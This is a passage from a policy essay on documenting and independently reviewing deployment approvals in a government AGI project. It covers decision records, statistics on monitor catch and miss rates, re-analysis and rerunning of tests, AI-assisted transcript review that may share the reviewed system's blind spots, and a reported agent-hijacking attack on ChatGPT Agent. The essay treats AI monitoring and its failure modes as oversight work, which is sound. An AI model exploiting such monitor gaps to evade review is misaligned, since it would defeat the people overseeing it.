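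The thin version of the record contains the operator's package, a note from the program office that the package is complete, and a signed page adopting the operator's reasons. The full version has the same package and signed page, with the earlier documents attached.

| What a reviewer would look for | Thin record | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| When the pass mark became 95 | No date | Officials set it in March, two months before the final test |
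| Earlier results | None | The monitor caught 88 in April, and the operator then improved it |
| Discarded tests | None mentioned | The operator dropped 12 of 60, and government staff examined all 12 |
| Objections | None mentioned | An engineer thought the attempts were too easy to catch |
| Options the operator did not write | None | A trial with 50 researchers |
| Conditions for reversal | None | A second test during the first month |

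The engineer who objected, an employee of the operator, pointed out that the 100 attempts closely resembled the examples the operator had used to build the monitor. Government staff responded by writing 20 attempts of a different kind, and the monitor caught 19. This was encouraging but not conclusive, because a monitor that catches only 80% of attempts would catch at least 19 of 20 about 7% of the time. The official therefore wrote in a separate note, before signing, that they would withdraw the approval if the monitor caught fewer than 90 of 100 new attempts during the first month.

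The staff also worked out whether 50 researchers would be enough. If each researcher ran ten sessions a day for 20 working days, 50 researchers would run 10,000 sessions and 200 would run 40,000. If a certain failure happened on average once in 10,000 sessions, the smaller trial would have a 63% chance of producing it at least once and the larger trial a 98% chance. The official preferred the larger trial because the project needed to know about the failure and the isolated machines would contain it. The operator never gave this reason for choosing 200. An official who worried more about the failure itself might have chosen 50, since the larger trial would be expected to produce four failures instead of one.

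The official also had specific reasons for rejecting the other options. With 900 researchers, the monitor would flag about 90 sessions a day, but reviewers could check only 25. The ten-week wait would have allowed tests of tasks lasting several days, but nobody could attempt such tasks in a one-hour session. Refusal would have left researchers with the previous system and slowed their work by about three weeks. The official would have accepted that delay if the monitor had missed the pass mark.

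A reviewer who saw only the signed page could not tell these decisions apart. The April failure, the staff's own 20 attempts and the trial with 50 researchers distinguish them, because none of this evidence came from the operator's package. The March date is also good evidence if someone outside the project received a copy in March. The thin record does not prove that the official was careless, since they may have asked good questions without anyone recording them. But the government could not show that they had, and the Pentagon testing office had the same problem when GAO asked for its files.

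### Can anyone measure a formality?

A reviewer with dozens of decisions to check can't judge officials by the override rate alone. This rate is the share of recommendations that an official refuses or changes, and a low one may mean either that the advice was good or that the official missed bad advice. Suppose one operator gives bad advice in 2% of cases and its official catches all of it, while another gives bad advice in 20% of cases and its official catches a tenth of it. Both officials have an override rate of 2%, but the second lets through 18 bad proposals in every 100.

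The numbers would also be small. An official who sees 12 proposals a year and refuses a tenth of them on average would refuse none in 28% of years. If an agency set a target for overrides, officials could easily meet it by making trivial changes.

Edits to drafts are slightly more informative, as long as the reviewer looks at what changed. A single change to a threshold could alter the decision, but grammar corrections are little evidence of the official's judgment, however many there are. The reviewer can't infer anything from a lack of edits if government staff helped write the first draft, as they did with the Pentagon's close air support report.

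The time between delivery and approval is most useful for ruling out a full review. If an official approves a 300-page package two hours after receiving it, the approval must rest on something other than a full reading, though that could be months of following the tests. A three-week gap doesn't show that the official reviewed the package carefully, because it may have sat unread for all but an hour of that time.

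An agency could test its review more directly by planting an error in a package, such as a pass rate that does not match the underlying results, and seeing whether anyone finds it before the official signs. Airport security agencies test their screeners similarly. Someone would have to stop the approval if nobody noticed the error, and the official might resent the trick, but the agency would probably learn more from a few such tests than from years of override rates. An easier method is to ask the official to explain the decision with nobody from the operator in the room.

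### Paperwork, borrowed drafts and secrecy

One objection to requiring a written record is that agencies can produce the documents without reconsidering their plans. NNSA's lithium project gives this objection some support. After GAO's criticism, NNSA carried out a new analysis that, according to GAO, objectively considered alternatives ranging from keeping the old facility to outsourcing. GAO closed its recommendation as implemented. NNSA's later budget request nevertheless suggested that it would build a new facility at Y-12, its original preference. GAO's account does not show whether the new building was the best option all along or whether NNSA did a careful analysis that was never going to change its plans.

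The analysis was also slow. NNSA submitted its original statement of need in January 2015 and approved the analysis in April 2017. A deployment decision cannot wait two years, because by then the system would be obsolete. An AGI project could save time by setting its questions and thresholds once, reusing them for similar systems, and logging each test automatically as it runs. It could also reserve the full record for decisions that are hard to undo, while a decision to give 20 more people access to a system that 200 already use might need only a page.

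Another worry is that the operator would draft the record as well as the recommendation. The operator has to write some of the record because it runs the tests, but officials should write the thresholds, their own questions and the reasons for rejecting each alternative. If the operator drafts those too, the record is only a longer version of the decision package. Overworked staff might also ask an AI system to write the reasons, perhaps the same system they are reviewing, so the record of authorship should include any AI drafting.

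For the parts of the record that the operator prepares, the government needs the underlying material. In environmental reviews, the Department of Energy can ask an applicant for any technical information it used, developed or considered, including correspondence. It can also take over a draft that looks inadequate. A contract could give the government the same rights in an AGI project and have the operator's machines send it a copy of each result as soon as a test finished. The operator would then have to explain any test it discarded, because the government would already have the result.

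Secrecy is harder to deal with, because the public would probably never see most of the record. Under its environmental procedures, the Energy Department tries to put classified material in a separate appendix and publish the rest. If that would leave nothing meaningful to publish, it withholds the whole document but must still prepare it and use it in making the decision. An AGI project could often publish the date officials set the thresholds, the number of discarded tests and whether anyone objected, without revealing how the system works.

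Reviewers of the full record would need security clearances. Inspectors general, who audit agencies from the inside, have broad rights to their agencies' records, but the president can remove them, and the defense secretary can block some of their audits on national security grounds. Congressional committees are more independent of the project and control its money, though agencies sometimes resist their requests. Congress could avoid such disputes by requiring, in the law that funds the project, that the committees receive each record within 30 days of the decision. Few committee staff could judge whether a monitoring test was well designed, but most could notice if a threshold was written after the test it was supposed to govern.

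## Independent analysis and the case for relying on the operator

In the fuller of the two invented records, government staff tested the monitor with 20 attempts of their own, so the official had at least one result that did not come from the operator. An AGI project would need much more independent analysis, meaning work on the evidence by people who do not answer to the operator and can reach a different result. This can be a few days of spreadsheet work or a permanent office inside the data center, and the two catch different kinds of mistakes.

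### Five levels of checking

| What reviewers do | Access they need | Skill they need | What they can catch | What they will miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the operator's summary | The decision package | General technical knowledge | Contradictions, missing options, conclusions that go beyond the scores | Anything the operator left out |
| Re-analyze its raw data | Every score and transcript, with the test settings | Statistics, and practice in reading transcripts | Averages that hide bad cases, wrong grading | Most faults in how the operator ran the test |
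| Rerun its tests | The exact system, the test code and computing power | Engineers who can run large models | Faulty setups, lucky results, invented scores | Dangers the tests do not cover |
| Design new tests | The same, plus freedom to choose methods | Specialists in hacking, biology or model behavior | Dangers the operator overlooked or avoided | Problems in training that leave no trace in the tests |
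| Inspect the project from inside | Staff, logs, meetings and unreleased versions | Investigators who know AI well enough to ask the right questions | Dropped tests, ignored incidents, pressure on engineers | Whatever nobody noticed or recorded |

Even re-analysis can change a decision. Suppose an operator's summary states that its monitor missed harmful behavior in 10 of 1,000 test sessions, or 1%. The raw data show two misses in 950 short sessions and eight in 50 long ones. The monitor missed harmful behavior in 16% of the long sessions, which matters a lot if researchers want to use the system for long tasks. A statistician could find this in an afternoon without access to the system.

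One reason to rerun an operator's tests is that the operator may have missed a dangerous capability by chance. If a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, an operator that tries ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it succeed. Reviewers who try 100 times have less than a 1% chance of missing it.

Deeper access can reveal problems that an outsider could hardly find from a published report, such as the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own internal AI agents that the evaluation group METR reported in October 2026. It does not replace the cheaper work. An inspector who sits in on the operator's meetings might learn that it dropped 12 tests, but someone would still have to rerun them.

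### Pay, careers, data and tools

Reviewers can be independent of an operator in one respect and depend on it in another, most obviously for pay. Anthropic pitched a draft bill to Congress in 2026 that would let AI companies pay their own evaluators, provided the payment is "not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition would rule out a bonus for a favorable result, but an evaluator who finds too many faults could still lose the next contract.

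The government would fund the reviewers of a government project in any case, so their independence depends on which office controls the money. If the program office that promised the White House a working system also sets the reviewers' budget, the reviewers are independent of the operator but still under pressure not to delay the project.

It is harder to protect analysts' independence from their career interests. Bien and Prasad, in a 2016 article in the medical journal BMJ, followed doctors who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). More than half of those who left the agency went to work or consult for the drug industry. That does not prove they had been lenient, since companies may prefer to hire tough reviewers who know what the agency requires. But while a drug reviewer has dozens of possible employers, someone who specializes in testing frontier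 AI has only a few, and the operator might be one of them.

Independence of data means reviewers get the results without the operator selecting them first. The government has to secure this in the original contract, because it may have little bargaining power later. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* recounts a 2006 GAO report on weapons programs, including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft, for which the Army and Air Force had not obtained the technical data rights they needed. This limited their ability to change how they maintained the equipment. An AGI project that owned its model but lacked rights to the test code and training logs would have a similar problem much sooner.

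Reviewers who are otherwise independent may still depend on the operator's tools. Anthropic's July search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts. At one minute each, a person would need 2,350 hours to read them, more than a year of full-time work, so any team checking an AGI project would use AI to do most of the reading. The most capable model available might be the operator's own, or even the system under review. Such a model could share the blind spots of the system it was checking, or accept its excuses. A model from another company would reduce this risk, but it might be weaker, and models trained on similar text can make similar mistakes. Reviewers could plant 50 transcripts of known bad behavior among the real ones and count how many the AI flagged. They could also read a random sample themselves, which would give some idea of whether the AI was missing kinds of misbehavior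 nobody had thought to plant.

### How drug reviewers and rocket engineers do it

The FDA usually checks a company's account of what a drug trial found. The company submits data on individual patients, and the agency's statisticians repeat the main analyses and try others. Its inspectors also visit some of the hospitals and clinics to compare the data with the original records.

In 2000, the Journal of the American Medical Association published a large trial of the arthritis drug Celebrex, which seemed to cause fewer ulcers than older painkillers. The article covered only the first six months of the trial, but the FDA's reviewers also had the later data. Over the full period, the advantage in serious ulcer complications largely disappeared. Even careful doctors could not have learned this from the article alone.

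Re-analysis can also produce false alarms. In 2010, an FDA reviewer examined patient records from a trial of the diabetes drug Avandia and argued that the company had mishandled cases of heart problems in ways that favored the drug. The FDA restricted Avandia that year, partly because of other evidence, and ordered an outside re-examination of the trial. The re-examination largely supported the company's original results, and the FDA lifted most of the restrictions in 2013. An AI official should expect some disputes like this and have a way to settle them that doesn't automatically favor the more worried side.

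FDA review is slow and expensive by the standards of AI. The agency aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug within ten months of accepting it for review. In fiscal year 2026 it charged about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data, whether or not it approved the drug. Even with that time and money, the agency does not repeat the trial but relies on the company for the patients and the measurements, though it can discuss the trial's design beforehand and demand another trial afterward.

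The Aerospace Corporation is a nonprofit contractor with more than 4,000 employees that runs a federally funded research center for the Space Force. Its engineers check the rockets that carry American military satellites. They follow a rocket through design, manufacturing and testing, and do their own calculations, including of structural loads and the flight path. Before a launch, the corporation gives the responsible commander its own assessment of whether the rocket is ready, but the commander makes the decision.

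The military cut back its oversight of launch companies in the 1990s, and three Titan IV missions in a row failed between August 1998 and April 1999. A review led by the retired general Larry Welch recommended restoring much of the lost engineering oversight. The military did so and then had a long run of successful launches, but it also switched to newer rockets, so the restored oversight doesn't explain all of the improvement.

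The third of those missions failed because someone had entered a number in the upper stage's software with the decimal point in the wrong place. Independent checkers had verified the design of that part of the software, but not the number the rocket flew with. Reviewers of an AI system could easily make the same mistake if they tested a version from two weeks before the deployed one, or the right version with different safeguards.

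Some cost figures exist for a related task, certifying rockets for military launches. In 2014 General William Shelton, then head of the Air Force's space command, said that certifying SpaceX's Falcon 9 was taking about 100 people and $60 million. The military approves a new type of rocket far less often than it launches one. Still, $60 million would be 2% of the cost of a $3 billion training run.

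The Aerospace Corporation does not build rockets, so it gains nothing from approving a particular company's vehicle. But its money comes from a military that wants its satellites in orbit on time, and before Challenger's last launch the worst pressure came from the government customer. A second contractor also only partly solves the original problem if the deciding official can't understand either one. The Pentagon's testing office relied on a nonprofit contractor too, and GAO found it hard to tell who had done the thinking there. Even so, an official with two contractors can see where they disagree and ask about that, which is a great help if the official doesn't know where to start.

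### Who would check the AI companies

The US government already tests some AI models jointly with their developers, and its testers have found problems that the developers missed. In September 2025, OpenAI described two security flaws that the federal testing center CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI's staff combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Officials who only read OpenAI's own test results would not have learned of the attack, because nobody at OpenAI had tried it.

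Joint testing works less well when the government needs to disagree with the developer. Relying on the developer's staff and computing power matters little when both sides want to fix a bug, but it could matter a great deal when the results might lead to a cancelled release.

The June 2026 executive order on AI security added a classified process for deciding which models the government should examine. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside could catch the agency's errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory act as assessors, with federal agencies keeping the final say. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do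 not depend on AI developers for money. This is close to the Aerospace model. An AGI project would have to choose the center carefully, though, because a laboratory that hoped to become the next operator would have an incentive to criticize the current one.

Private auditors will arrive sooner. In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by January 31. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could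 apparently meet the December deadline whether its auditor reruns its tests or only reads its summaries. Until the companies publish the auditors' terms of access, the accord is weak evidence of independent analysis.

Bills in Congress would go further, though none is law. In November, two House Democrats and a Republican outlined the SAFE AI Act, which the Republican, Celeste Maloy, described as bringing in "an outside set of eyes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The December discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. CAISI could also require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe these provisions in *The strongest AI bills yet* and consider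 the draft the strongest of three serious bills. They think its biggest weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, but would rely on independent verification organizations to test it. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act would also use private verifiers, which a new Commerce Department official would license and oversee, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that GAO would report each year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the companies they audited. This is a sensible precaution, since an auditing industry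 with about five big customers could quickly become too close to them.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggested that because there are only about five frontier labs, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. This argument applies even more strongly to a government AGI project, which would have one operator. The institute also criticized a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, developers could release a model before the evaluation was finished.

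All three bills are about companies that develop AI, so Congress would have to clarify whether any of them covered a government-owned system. The SAFE draft's evaluators would suit a GOCO project run by the Energy Department because they would work for the Commerce Department, which would not have promised the system to anyone.

### The case for relying on the operator

The operator knows the system best, and an outsider can misread results that the operator's staff would understand at once, as the FDA's reviewer may have done with Avandia. The operator also has its own reasons to avoid a disaster. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, its staff may search less hard for problems if officials routinely overrule them, especially on the advice of people who know less.

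This is a good case for listening to the operator, but the ChatGPT Agent flaws are evidence against relying on the operator alone. OpenAI knew its product far better than CAISI did and was still wrong about two of its weaknesses. People who build something tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they built it. A reviewer who knows much less can still find an attack the builders didn't consider, particularly if the builders have to answer the reviewer's questions.

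The objection about delay is harder to answer. In the 1980s, the FDA often took more than two years to review a new drug, and some patients died waiting for drugs that worked. Delaying an AI system could also cause harm if the system would have found security flaws before an enemy did. Fully duplicating the operator's work would require a second team of researchers, who would probably have to come from the operator.

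But much of the FDA's delay came from having too few reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more, and the typical review time fell to about a year. Independent analysis also doesn't require duplicating everything. Aerospace doesn't build a second rocket, and it begins work long before the launch, so it has answers to most of its questions by the time the commander needs them.

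Hiring would be a bigger obstacle than funding. An earlier House draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the Institute for Law & AI, which is small compared with the cost of training frontier models. But the government's main pay scale stops just under $200,000 a year, and a good AI researcher can earn several times that at a private company. Some of the best people would turn the government down, and others would leave after two years. An agency can partly avoid this by using a federally funded research center, whose employees are outside the federal pay scale, or by borrowing specialists from universities. Re-analyzing test data also takes a good statistician, not someone who can invent a new training method, and the FDA has employed many good statisticians even though drug companies paid more.

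### When the contractor objects to the official

The arguments so far assume that the official is trying to protect the public, but an AGI could be dangerous in the hands of an official who wasn't. Spying on millions of citizens, for example, used to require thousands of people, some of whom might have refused or told a reporter. A capable AI system might do most of that work for a few people at the top. The operator would be one of the few parties able to recognize such a use and in a position to refuse it, since it would have lawyers, a reputation to lose, and engineers who could find other jobs. If officials had all the analysis done by employees they could fire or reassign, they might remove the last people able to stop them.

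Contractors have objected before. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing their company's work on the Pentagon's Maven program. Google kept the contract but declined to seek follow-on work, as Trope recounts.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon went much further. The company signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept such a term, and the company refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems presented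 a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. This timeline comes from the court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The Pentagon held that the law should set the limits and that a supplier should not add its own. A spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operated without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. There is a serious democratic argument for this position, because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Anthropic to set these limits. A commander also can't rely on a tool if its maker might object to the plan halfway through.

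Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. He also thought that the law had not caught up with AI, which could assemble scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of a person's life. On this view, allowing "any lawful use" gives officials powers that Congress never really considered.

The two limits Anthropic wanted rest on different grounds. One depends on whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets, a largely technical question that its developer can judge better than most officials can. The other concerns whether the government may use AI to watch its citizens. That is a question about rights, which a company has no special authority to settle, but if Congress has not settled it, a contract clause may be the only protection for now.

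Courts have ruled for both sides without settling who should decide how the military uses AI. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the department's measures in March, and in August found one of its two designations of Anthropic unlawful. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a different law. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for its view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. Anthropic was weighing its options after the ruling, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

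Anthropic's refusal had mixed results as a check on officials. The Pentagon did not get the terms it wanted from Anthropic, and the dispute became public, which gave voters and Congress a chance to react. But the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department soon after the refusal.

A GOCO operator might have less power to refuse than Anthropic did. Anthropic owned its model and had many other customers, whereas the operator would probably not own the system and might have no customer for that work except the government. Ordinary federal contracts also require a contractor to keep working during a dispute, as Trope explains, so an operator that stopped could be in breach. But the government would struggle to replace the only company that knew how to run its system, and an official who depended on that company for every test result could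 not easily tell whether a refusal was principled or an attempt to get a better contract.

So the argument supports protecting the operator's right to object, which doesn't require giving it control of the evidence. The contract could name uses that the operator may refuse and protect the jobs of its engineers who take concerns to Congress or an inspector general. The operator would still have to hand over its raw data. Independent reviewers could also help catch misuse, such as an order to search for the president's critics, because they would already be reading the logs that recorded it. Some of them would need to report to someone other than the deciding official.

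### What a small team could manage

A small government team with the right skills could check a useful part of an operator's work. Suppose the approving official had four specialists, each with 1,200 hours a year for technical review, and received 12 decision packages a year. Split equally, that time would allow 400 hours per package. Reading a 300-page package would take 60 hours, or 15 for each specialist. Re-analyzing the main results might take another 200, leaving 140 for rerunning a few tests. Designing a good new test could easily take 1,000 hours, so the team could not do it within a package's 400. These figures are guesses, but their proportions are probably about right.

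An equal split would be a poor use of the team, however. If nine of the packages were small extensions of earlier approvals and took 100 hours each, the other three could have 1,300 hours each, enough to read the package, re-analyze the data, rerun the most important tests and design one new one. For subjects such as biological weapons, the team would need an outside laboratory. The team would also need at least two more people inside the project all year, because inspectors who visit for a week see mostly what their hosts have prepared.

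When the decision is about scaling, there is no new system to test yet. The team could instead check the operator's forecast by applying the operator's method to its results from smaller systems and seeing whether it would have correctly predicted the last system's results.

Four people working full time would need about eight weeks to complete 1,300 hours of work. A team that first saw the evidence on Tuesday morning could not finish by Thursday, so the work would have to start about two months before the package arrived.
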